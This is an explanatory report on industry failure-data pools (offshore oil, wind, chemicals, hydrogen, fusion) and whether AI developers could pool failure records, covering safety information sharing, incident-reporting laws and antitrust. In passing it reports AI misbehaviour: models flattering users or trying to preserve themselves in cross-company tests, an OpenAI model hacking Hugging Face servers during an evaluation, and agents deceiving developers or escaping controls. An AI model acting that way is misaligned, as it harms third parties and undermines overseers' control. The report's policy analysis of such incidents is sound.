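Other industries have tried to copy OREDA, with mixed results. Owners of British offshore wind farms have pooled data since 2015, but as monthly totals instead of individual failure records. American chemical companies designed a stricter version of OREDA in the 1990s, and the project had ended by late 2016. Researchers in Norway proposed a hydrogen version in 2025, but nobody seems to have built it yet. Engineers whose industry has no shared database have to combine failure rates from older databases. For one component of a planned fusion research facility, those rates differ by a factor of 11,000.

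### Offshore wind: SPARTA

*Challenges in the reliability and maintainability data collection for offshore wind turbines* (Hameed, Vatn and Heggset, 2011) proposed a shared database and described OREDA as the state of the art. It categorized the likely problems of collecting the data and noted that moving from land to sea brought new difficulties at every stage from design to maintenance. Offshore failure rates remained scarce. *On the sensitivity of wind turbine failure rate estimates to failure definitions* (Anderson, 2023) noted that one of the main reviews of the field listed only two studies that gave any. Anderson also considered published rates hard to compare because the studies were so inconsistent.

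SPARTA (System Performance, Availability and Reliability Trend Analysis) is a joint industry project that began in January 2014. Its sponsors are ORE Catapult, a research centre with core funding from the British government, and The Crown Estate, which manages the UK seabed. Bdaily's *Collaborative £850k programme to boost wind turbine tech* (2014) named OREDA as the project's inspiration and reported that equipment failures had cost the industry £150 million in 2012.

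Wind farm owners wanted to know how other farms performed, but did not want to reveal their own figures. Conaill Soraghan, who led ORE Catapult's data team, told Windpower International that anyone who knows a site's output, failure rates and number of technician visits can soon work out how much it costs to run and how much money it makes. Even so, every owner and operator of a UK offshore wind farm had signed up by the time SPARTA went live on 1 July 2015. The first year was free. Soraghan also gave some of the credit to The Crown Estate, which has influence over developers because they need its seabed.

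Each month, each owner calculates and uploads up to 159 figures for a wind farm, such as the number of outages per turbine. SPARTA combines the figures and gives members more than 500 benchmarks. A member sees how its own farm compares with the rest but, unlike in OREDA, does not see individual failures. The comparison can still show a company that it is doing worse than it thought. Mona Riis of Equinor, who became co-chair of the steering group in 2018, said that a company might be proud of its 98% availability until it found that it ranked seventh out of 16.

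The owners had all defined availability differently, so ORE Catapult met each of them to agree on common definitions, which it published in a handbook. ORE Catapult also audits selected data, according to its *SPARTA*.

Frontier Economics' *Evaluation of ORE Catapult Impact, 2013-23* (2025) found "strong evidence" that competitors would not have shared this much data without a trusted, neutral host. The evaluators interviewed ORE Catapult's staff as well as outsiders and did not publish the full case study, so readers can't check how strong the evidence is. But the owners kept taking part after the free year ended and they had to pay a subscription.

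SPARTA has grown from 25 wind farms with 1,607 turbines in 2021/22 to 31 farms with 1,947 turbines, but it has never covered the whole industry. It included 77% of the UK's operating offshore capacity in late 2018, according to ORE Catapult's *New SPARTA report provides insights* (2018). Windpower International later put the figure at 60% and reported that some owners had entered only part of their fleets. Ørsted and Vattenfall were on ORE Catapult's earlier list of members but are not among the five partners it names now, though the current list may be incomplete.

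### Why SPARTA's figures are hard to use in a risk model

SPARTA's figures for major repairs look like the failure rates an analyst would want. A major repair is one that needs a jack-up vessel, a ship that stands on the seabed on legs while its crane lifts heavy parts. *Performance & Reliability Report 2025* (Yardley, Isaacs and Suryawanshi, 2026) puts the rate at 0.09 major repairs per turbine per year, or about 175 a year for 1,947 turbines.

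However, these repairs are far from independent. The vessels are expensive, so owners repair 5.4 components on average in each campaign, and some have postponed a repair until more parts needed replacing. The 175 repairs represent only about 32 campaigns. The repair rate is also highest at farms that are three to six years old, when the manufacturer's warranty typically ends and owners want the manufacturer to pay for any remaining problems. An analyst who treated the repair rate as a failure rate could wrongly conclude that components wear heavily at that age.

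A few farms can also change the rate for the whole pool. That rate was 0.21 per turbine in 2021/22, more than twice the earlier average, and had fallen to 0.06 by 2024/25. ORE Catapult's *Portfolio Review 2021/22* (2023) traced a peak in blade repairs at farms around four to five years old to a small number of farms that had carried out repair campaigns.

Yardley and colleagues found no significant link between particular component failures and the turbine's manufacturer. This is weak evidence that the three manufacturers' turbines are equally reliable, because major repairs are rare and one manufacturer had supplied only a single farm in the pool. Any benchmark for that manufacturer alone would reveal the farm's figures.

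Forced outages, in which a turbine has to stop because of a fault or alarm, are much more common. SPARTA's members sort them with a shared taxonomy, but they often can't say what failed. In the 2021/22 review, members couldn't trace 44% of outages in the transmission system, which passes the generator's power to the grid, to a subsystem. When several alarms sound together, members are supposed to treat the first as the most likely cause. ORE Catapult warned that people often wrongly blame the control system because it takes most of the measurements.

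The number of outages per turbine then rose from 34 in 2023/24 to 63 in 2024/25, while lost production fell by more than a third. If turbines had become almost twice as unreliable, they would probably have lost more production. The rise in outages seems more likely to reflect a change in how farms counted alarms or in which farms reported.

Even the agreed definition of availability became less useful over time. Britain's grid sometimes can't carry all the power that wind farms produce, so its operator tells some of them to cut output. SPARTA counts this as lost production. Average availability in 2021/22 was the lowest SPARTA had recorded, but when ORE Catapult removed the estimated effect of these cuts, it was better than in other recent years. The cuts exceeded 8% of potential offshore production in 2024, so uncorrected availability increasingly depends on the grid as well as the turbines.

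New technology makes it hard to predict how turbines will age. SPARTA has data from farms more than 17 years old, but newer farms use different turbines and are often further out to sea. ORE Catapult pointed out that manufacturers may already have fixed the faults seen at older farms, and that new designs may introduce others.

### Chemicals: a stricter OREDA

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), set up the Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD) in the 1990s. More than 20 participants worked on it in its early years, including oil, chemical and industrial gas companies, insurers, consultants and equipment manufacturers.

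CCPS's *Bylaws for the Process Equipment Reliability Database* (1997) resembled OREDA's rules in some ways. Participants paid an entry fee and yearly fees, latecomers paid extra, and each participant had one vote on the steering committee. But CCPS's director appointed the committee's chair and could reject its decisions. CCPS could also close the project if it ran short of data or money, so participants had much less control than OREDA's members.

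Thomas and Moosemiller (2001), in *Establishing a Data Farm to Harvest Quality Information*, acknowledged a large debt to OREDA but criticised its method. Thomas worked for the industrial gas company Air Products, and Moosemiller for DNV, which wrote PERD's software. They called OREDA's approach data mining, because collectors have to interpret whatever a company's maintenance system contains. PERD would "farm" data instead, by deciding before anything failed what staff should record.

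For each type of equipment, a committee defined its boundary and listed everything the equipment had to do. From that list, the committee derived all the ways the equipment could fail, and then chose the facts that staff would need to record at each test, inspection or repair. Staff would enter only those facts, and the software would use fixed rules to work out the failure mode, so two companies would be less likely to code the same event differently.

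This produced longer lists of failure modes than OREDA's. In OREDA's 1997 handbook, the critical failures of a level sensor were failing to operate on demand and operating when it shouldn't. For a level transmitter, PERD also distinguished a frozen reading from one above 100%. Thomas and Moosemiller assumed that OREDA listed only the failure modes found in companies' files. If so, a failure mode might have occurred but been left out because nobody recorded it.

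PERD also gave each failure mode its own starting date, a simple way to keep analysts from underestimating the rate of failures that a company began recording late. Suppose a company has recorded leaks from 100 valves for five years, but started recording slow opening only last year and has found two cases. If an analyst divides the two cases by all 500 valve-years, the rate is 0.4 per 100 valve-years. But the company recorded slow opening for only 100 of those valve-years, so the correct rate is 2 per 100, five times as high.

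To contribute data, a company had to write a quality plan stating which failure modes it could track and how it would train staff to record them. Approval of the plan included certifying the starting dates. CCPS's 1998 book *Guidelines for Improving Plant Reliability Through Data Collection and Analysis* also covers checks on data before acceptance, audits, recertification of contributors, and appeals.

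Thomas and Moosemiller admitted that this approach delayed the start and produced less data at first. By the time they wrote, DNV had finished the first version of the software, and companies were testing it on a few types of equipment. Nine years later, Chevron and Air Products were using it for relief valves, according to *Semi-Automated Work Process for Capturing Relief Valve Proof Test Data* (2010). Trained technicians at a test shop recorded each valve's condition on arrival and exported the results in a compatible format. Relief valves suit a strict system because every test gives a result and a known number of demands. But Air Products had employed one of PERD's main advocates, so its use of the software is weak evidence of how widely PERD had spread.

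CCPS later made contributing much easier. Companies could choose their own equipment and send the data in an Excel spreadsheet or an Access database, according to AIChE's *Process Equipment Reliability Database (PERD)*. The same page lists the project as complete as of 6 December 2016 and closed to new volunteers. AIChE does not seem to have published how many failures PERD collected.

The database has ended, but its taxonomies are still available. AIChE's *Taxonomy Purchase Form* lists five at $50 each, including ones for piping and relief valves. A company can use them to organise its own records, but they contain no failure rates.

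### Hydrogen: a proposal called HYREDA

Risk analysts in the hydrogen industry often borrow failure rates from oil and gas. In *Towards a reliability database for hydrogen equipment*, Kråkenes, Lee and colleagues (2025) proposed replacing these rates with data from a new shared database, HYREDA. Most of these researchers work for SINTEF, which used to manage OREDA and would be an obvious candidate to run HYREDA.

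Kråkenes and colleagues reviewed the existing hydrogen collections and concluded that none was a real reliability database. HIAD, a European collection, has more than 700 entries, which describe the event, the facility, the consequences and the lessons learned. It has no measure of exposure, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The American H2Tools collection has more than 220 incidents and near misses, but its equipment categories are too broad. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory had maintenance data from 44 fuelling stations in 2020. Kråkenes and colleagues considered its system perhaps the best structured, though it did not define failure modes well enough.

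HYREDA would keep OREDA's separate records for equipment, failures and maintenance, but with new equipment types, boundaries and failure modes. In OREDA, some fields are compulsory and others should be complete in at least 85% of records. Kråkenes and colleagues feared that too many such requirements would discourage companies, so they suggested starting HYREDA with only the most essential fields.

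Kråkenes and colleagues used a pressure swing adsorber, which purifies hydrogen by passing gas through vessels filled with materials that trap impurities, to show why borrowed data are inadequate. OREDA has a category for adsorbers but no failure data on them, so they used its figures for vessels in general. The rate for vessels is 91 critical failures per million hours, of which 46 are abnormal instrument readings and only 7 are leaks of the contents to the outside.

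OREDA's boundary for a vessel excludes the inlet and outlet valves. An adsorber system with four vessels has 20 valves that switch the gas between them, and an earlier calculation of its failure rate counted only those valves. An analyst who used only OREDA's vessel figure or only that calculation would leave out a large part of the system. Even combining the two would not show whether hydrogen leaks more often than the fluids in OREDA's vessels, which matters because hydrogen ignites so easily.

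Kråkenes and colleagues objected to expanding OREDA instead of starting a new database. They said its members had little interest in hydrogen and already struggled to supply enough recent data on their existing equipment. They also thought OREDA had succeeded partly because its members and their data were similar. OREDA may be more willing to expand than they supposed, since its current phase includes an extension to lower-carbon equipment.

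The closest project under way is SAFEN, a joint industry project on hydrogen, ammonia and carbon capture and storage. Its participants have written a specification for a database of leaks and other losses of containment. This is a sensible place to start because fires and explosions usually follow a leak. But a leak database would be of little use in predicting how often an adsorber will stop working or how many spare parts it needs.

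### Documented and likely causes of weak uptake

Confidentiality is the best-documented obstacle, at least for wind. An expert group on turbine reliability data in the international research programme IEA Wind named it as one of its main challenges and had great difficulty getting failure data. Soraghan's account of British owners agrees. SPARTA got around the problem by asking for monthly totals, which reveal less than failure records but are also less useful to a risk analyst.

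Kråkenes and colleagues listed other obstacles for hydrogen. Many plants are too new to have much failure history. Companies lack common definitions and have little money for collecting data, and no regulation requires them to collect it. Hydrogen has also lacked the high-profile accidents that pushed oil companies to work together. The list is based on the judgement of well-informed researchers rather than a survey of companies, so it can't show which obstacle matters most.

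CCPS does not seem to have explained why PERD ended. Its bylaws allowed it to close the project for lack of data or money, but "complete" could mean either of these or neither. PERD most likely ended because companies had to do too much before they got anything back. They had to write a quality plan, train staff and often change their own records for a database that was still nearly empty. The later invitation to send a spreadsheet suggests that CCPS had come to see this as a problem.

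OREDA had taken the opposite approach, starting with a handbook based on existing records. Its early data were probably worse than PERD's would have been, but engineers could use them within a few years. SPARTA also offered early benefits, with a free first year and new benchmarks every month.

Changing technology is a weaker explanation for low participation. It makes old failure rates less relevant, but SPARTA gained wind farms while turbines were getting larger and moving further offshore. Companies may even be keener to share data on new equipment, since none of them has much experience with it.

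### Combining old databases instead

Fusion researchers have to estimate failure rates for equipment that few facilities have used. *A reliability data aggregation method for fusion-oriented research facilities* presents a method for combining existing data sources for IFMIF-DONES, a planned facility for testing fusion reactor materials. The facility's designers want it to be available 70% of the time.

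The method begins with a panel of experts, who score each existing record by how closely its equipment and operating conditions match the new facility's. The analyst leaves out records below a chosen score, then fits a gamma distribution to each remaining failure rate. Many sources give only an average, so for these the analyst assumes that the 95th percentile is five times the median. Finally, the analyst merges the distributions into one, either by matching the average and variance of the mixture or by finding the gamma distribution closest to the mixture, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

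The researchers tried the second and third steps on records from an earlier study, giving each record equal weight. The rates in this table are in failures per million hours.

| Component | Records | Lowest rate | Highest rate | Highest ÷ lowest | Merged average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum pump | 2 | 38 | 320 | 8 | 179 |
| Interface flange | 8 | 0.06 | 3.0 | 50 | 1.3 |
| Pressure sensor | 9 | 0.18 | 10 | 56 | 2.0 |
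| High-voltage transformer | 5 | 7.3 | 790 | 108 | 228 |
| Radio-frequency amplifier | 4 | 4.5 | 49,200 | 11,000 | 13,000 |

The four failure rates for the amplifier are 4.5, 5.5, 2,680 and 49,200 per million hours. At the lowest rate, an amplifier would fail about once in 25 years, and at the highest about once in 20 hours. The merged average rate is equivalent to one failure every 77 hours, and the highest record accounts for 95% of that rate. The median of the merged distribution is much lower, at about 500 failures per million hours, so an engineer would order far more spare amplifiers using the average than using the median.

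The researchers describe records for the same component and failure mode as fairly similar, but the amplifier records are not. Three of the four cover all failure modes, and those three include both the lowest and the highest rate. The two highest rates came without percentiles, so their uncertainty is assumed.

A simulation showed how much the method depends on having many sources. The researchers drew data from a known distribution with a standard deviation of 2.6 and added three dissimilar sources. With five genuine sources, matching the average and variance gave an estimate of 4.1 for the standard deviation, and the Kullback–Leibler method gave 3.7. Both estimates came close to the true value with 500 sources, but the real components had between two and nine sources each.

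The expert panel could discard the amplifier records that fit the new facility least well, but it would have to judge the fit from whatever description each database gives. A member of a pool like OREDA could look up the individual failures and see whether the worst amplifiers were prototypes, ran at much higher power, or belonged to a facility that counted every brief interruption as a failure.

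## What AI developers share with one another now

Leading AI developers warn one another about attacks on their models and about dangerous capabilities, and two of them have tested each other's models. They do not seem to pool counts of their own failures along with a measure of exposure, as OREDA's members do. New laws require them to report the worst incidents to governments, mostly in confidence. Competition law makes their lawyers cautious about sharing more. But the debate over competition law in late 2026 was mainly about whether rivals may agree to slow down, a much bigger step than sharing failure records.

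### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) is a non-profit organisation supported by six developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that all six had signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information, in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three types of information:

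| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
| Threats | People trying to break into or manipulate a model, and their methods |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help develop biological weapons, hack computers or act on its own |

Only the Frontier Model Forum's member companies take part so far. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which they may use what they learn, all related to safety or security. For example, a company could use a jailbreak shared by a rival to test and improve its own safeguards, but presumably not to tell customers that the rival's model is easier to misuse.

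The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. FMF has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, such as biology questions that a student or a terrorist might ask. It says the sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but it does not seem to have published how many items the companies shared or which safeguards they changed. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often the members exchange information.

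FMF has not announced anything like OREDA's reciprocity rule, so a member that contributes little may learn as much as one that contributes a lot.

The agreement seems useful for warning companies quickly, which is its purpose. If Google warns OpenAI about a jailbreak, OpenAI can check whether its own models have the same weakness. But neither company can calculate from the warning how often people try the jailbreak or how often it works. They would need to count attempts and successes in the same way to do that.

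Near misses don't clearly belong to any of the three types. If an AI agent breaks out of a test but harms nobody, its developer could report the event as a vulnerability or a worrying capability, or decide that it was neither. FMF argues that voluntary sharing is generally better than compulsory reporting for learning from near misses.

FMF's membership is also narrow. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, does not belong, and neither does any start-up. FMF plans to try sharing information with other leading AI developers.

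Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a separate body to set safety standards. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Standards could eventually give companies common definitions of failures, but nothing in the report suggests that the body would collect failure records.

### Testing a rival's models

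In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's publicly released models and published the results. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reported that Anthropic checked, among other things, whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm. Both companies found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks. VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse.

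These tests avoid some of the problems of a failure pool. The developer of the tested model doesn't choose which failures to report, and the tester applies one definition of failure to every model. The tester also knows the number of attempts, so it can calculate a failure rate. If 30 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts succeed, the rate is 3%.

That 3% is the chance of failure given that particular kind of attempt. A risk model would also need data on how often people make such attempts, which only the company running the AI can measure. Testers usually choose difficult prompts, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably much lower.

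Testing released models also comes too late to prevent a faulty release. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, cites a March 2026 article in Lawfare suggesting that antitrust worries may keep companies from testing one another's unreleased models. Those worries may be part of the reason, but developers have other good reasons not to show rivals their next products.

### What companies have to report

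California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents.

| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
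| EU AI Act | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Duty since August 2025; Commission can enforce it since August 2026 |

The EU's law requires only that companies report "without undue delay". The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply. A report under the code must describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's part in it and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025). The company then sends updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

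California's law requires much less: the date, a short description, the reason the event had to be reported, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The state could not calculate a failure rate from this information.

The California reports are exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary. EU authorities must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information. The law behind SafeOCS, which covers offshore drilling, bars regulators from using a report against the company that filed it. Neither the California law nor the EU law does this, so an AI developer's candid report may be used as evidence for a fine.

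Most importantly for a failure pool, the laws set a high threshold for reporting. Most of California's reportable events involve actual harm, such as a death or injury caused by losing control of a model. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, which counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

In summer 2026, an OpenAI model hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for a report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

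OpenAI itself disclosed the break-in, and other developers then began to publish their own worrying incidents, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026). These disclosures are more informative than anything the laws have made public, but each company decides which incidents to disclose.

GovAI wants governments to make companies report near misses too, including those during training, testing and internal use. FMF worries that a broad duty would overwhelm regulators with trivial reports and discourage companies from sharing early warning signs with one another. FMF represents the companies that would have to report, so it has an interest in a narrow duty, but its concern about discouraging openness is reasonable. GovAI partly accepts that concern by proposing trials of legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. SafeOCS combines both ideas,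 though its data are still incomplete.

The American rules may soon change. A proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would override state rules on incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A single federal rule could make reports easier to compare if it defines an incident clearly and not too narrowly.

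### Why public incident databases cannot give rates

Several organisations keep public databases of harm caused by AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, began at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and holds thousands of reports, mostly news articles. These databases are useful for learning what can go wrong, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from them.

Suppose that in one year a popular chatbot has 10 billion conversations, 200 of which cause serious harm, and journalists write about 40 of those. A less popular chatbot has 100 million conversations, 20 of which cause serious harm, and journalists write about one. The database would list 40 incidents for the popular chatbot and one for its rival, although a conversation with the rival is ten times as likely to cause serious harm.

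A researcher who knew the number of conversations could correct part of this error. Dividing 40 incidents by 10 billion conversations and 1 incident by 100 million gives 0.004 and 0.01 incidents per million conversations. Both rates are far too low. The less popular chatbot now looks worse, but by a factor of 2.5 instead of 10, because journalists missed a larger share of its failures.

A rise in reported incidents from year to year is hard to interpret because people may be using AI more, reporters may be paying more attention, or the models may be failing more often. The same event can appear in several news articles, so counting articles overstates the number of incidents.

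*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Its own definition includes near misses, but public databases rarely contain them, because an AI system that nearly causes harm doesn't usually make the news.

### What competition law says about sharing data

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain competition. Courts treat an agreement to fix prices as illegal whatever its purpose, but they usually judge an exchange of information by weighing its likely harms and benefits. The main worry is that the information will lead rivals to compete less, for example if they learn that none of them plans to cut prices.

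A list of failures carries little risk of this kind. The exposure data may be more sensitive. To calculate failures per million sessions, a pool needs each company's session count, which a rival could use to see how well a new product is selling.

American companies used to have a simple way to exchange such data safely. In the 1990s the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share responsibility for antitrust, described conditions under which they would normally not challenge an exchange. They wrote the rules for hospitals comparing prices and wages, but companies in other industries followed them too. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. Each published figure had to combine data from at least five contributors, with none supplying more than 25% of it, and it had to be impossible to work out any one contributor's data.

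Six AI developers could satisfy the first part of that last condition but might fail the second. Suppose they had 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of all sessions. The largest company would exceed the 25% limit, and leaving out some of its data would push the second-largest over the limit too. The third party would have to discard 30% of all sessions to bring both companies down to 25% of the remainder.

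The agencies withdrew these rules in 2023, partly because they thought modern software could extract more from aggregated data than the rules had allowed for. In late 2024 they also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on cooperation between competitors. They did so "without providing any replacement guidance", according to a comment quoted by the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank. By July 2026 the agencies were working on new guidelines, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

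Withdrawing the rules did not make exchanges illegal, but a company can no longer follow a checklist and must ask its lawyers to judge each case. RAPID-S53, the drilling industry's failure database, lets American competitors search individual records and apparently needed no exemption from antitrust law.

The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors recommend that companies pooling commercially sensitive information see only their own data and a combined figure for the others. They also suggest having an independent third party run the pool. This arrangement is close to how MITRE works. The guidelines set no minimum number of contributors. Unlike the companies in OREDA, an AI developer would be reporting failures of its own product, so its lawyers would have more reason to insist on combined figures.

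### The lawsuit over slowing down

The legal risk became a practical concern in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind responded publicly the same day. Three days later, Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported that the three companies were working together on safety measures.

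On 18 September, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They claim the public exchange amounted to an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

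The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the plaintiffs object to rivals deciding together to slow down, but not to a company deciding to do so for itself.

The lawsuit therefore isn't about sharing safety data. An agreement to release models later limits what customers can buy, whereas a failure database does not. The lawsuit may still make lawyers more nervous about any meeting between the same companies, since plaintiffs could describe a conversation about failures as part of a plan to delay products. It also shows that federal approval might not be enough, because customers can sue on their own.

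Amodei had foreseen the problem. He asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work on safety.

The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions so they can agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

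### Should Congress create an exemption?

In July, a Democratic and a Republican senator proposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain serious AI risks, including weapons development, attacks on critical infrastructure and models that evade human control. It would also let them agree to delay a model if they told the Justice Department first. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill.

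Supporters mainly argue that antitrust uncertainty stops useful cooperation even when it would be legal. An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw may need to call a counterpart at another company that day, but has to wait for a lawyer. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a rival's model. FMF's director told Congress that its members had been "fairly conservative" even in discussing how to detect distillation by Chinese companies, and had not discussed how to counter it.

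Cybersecurity provides a precedent for an exemption. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that sharing information about cyberattacks was generally legal, but companies remained uncertain, and the next year Congress protected such sharing by law. An article in Just Security argues that AI needs the same protection because a statement from federal agencies would not stop private lawsuits or claims under state law. Its writers gave the senators' offices input on the bill, so they are not neutral, but the September lawsuit supports their point about private plaintiffs.

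Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, adds that competition can push companies to cut corners on safety. If so, the usual assumption that customers benefit when rivals act independently is less reliable for AI.

Opponents worry that a few powerful companies would use safety as an excuse to compete less. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse. This suspicion has some precedent, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

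Antitrust experts consulted by the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also mostly opposed an exemption. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) quotes them anonymously. One pointed out that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition, and another feared that Congress would write rules that technology would soon make obsolete. Many would welcome guidance from the agencies, perhaps as a letter stating whether the agencies would challenge a specific plan. But the Chamber had asked about slowing or coordinating the release of new AI capabilities, so the answers don't show what the experts think of a failure database.

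The case for an antitrust exemption is fairly weak for a failure database alone. Supporters say that agency letters take months and existing protections require formal contracts, which suit urgent research badly. Neither is a problem for a database that companies plan for years and run under a contract. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, companies can notify the government of some joint projects, including ones that exchange research information. If they later lose an antitrust case over the project, they pay only actual damages instead of three times as much. The antitrust lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

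The Senate bill might not help such a database much. It covers only severe risks, so it would protect a record of an agent that escaped its developer's control but probably not a record of bad medical advice. Companies would have to prove that safety was essentially their only purpose, which could be difficult if their engineers also used the data to make products more reliable. The bill also deals only with antitrust law, so it would not stop an injured customer's lawyer from demanding a company's failure records.

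Guidance from the agencies therefore seems the better first step for sharing failure data. It would be quicker than a new law, and the agencies are already rewriting their guidelines. An exemption matters much more for agreements to delay models, because existing law gives companies less freedom to make them.

### Secrets that companies choose to keep

Antitrust law can't explain all the secrecy. In an independent assessment in November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal information but kept the right to remove anything non-public from the published report.

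Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on evidence readers could not see.

An antitrust exemption would not have changed that decision, because Anthropic was protecting its lead and perhaps also trying not to speed up a race it considers dangerous. A company might have the same reasons to withhold some failure records. For example, a description of how an agent escaped its controls could reveal how the company trains and monitors its agents and what tools it gives them. Employees of driverless-car companies gave a similar reason for not sharing crash data.

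However, METR was assessing research progress, which is among the most commercially sensitive information an AI company has. A count of how many times agents tried to bypass a control, and in how many sessions, would reveal much less. Anthropic was also willing to show an outside organisation evidence that it would not show its rivals.

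## Could an OREDA-style pool supply risk figures for AI?

A pool run like OREDA could probably show how often AI agents make fairly common mistakes and how well safeguards stop them. (An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands on a computer.) The pool could not show the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Nobody has built such a pool for AI, so these are inferences from other industries' pools, published proposals and simple arithmetic.

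### The numbers that AI risk models need

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, calculate risk by multiplying three numbers: how often something starts a dangerous chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to completion, and how much harm it does. For misuse, the first number depends on how many people try and how many attempts each makes in a year.

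In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the numbers for one kind, given an AI model's performance on standard tests. Language models role-playing as experts also supplied estimates. The human experts disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact results yet.

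Incident reports played little part in estimating AI's effect. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues considered them too scarce for robust statistics and not necessarily informative about new models. Modellers would still like measurements. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) models failures of AI agents using expert-assigned values, and leaves replacing these with data from working systems to future work.

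Developers' operating data could inform some of these numbers much better than others. The sorting in this table is an inference from what developers can observe:

| Number needed | Could operating data inform it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| How often an agent acts outside its task | Yes | Developers detect different shares of events |
| Share of dangerous actions that a safeguard stops | Yes, if developers also record blocked actions | Nobody notices some of the misses |
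| Harm when nothing stops the action | Partly | Customers see the damage, but developers often don't |
| Number of attackers and attempts | Partly | Attackers can use several services, or models they run themselves |
| Chance that an attack succeeds against its victim | Hardly | The outcome depends on the victim's defences |
| Money lost per attack | Hardly | Victims and insurers have the figures |
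| Chance of an unprecedented catastrophe | No | There are no cases to count |

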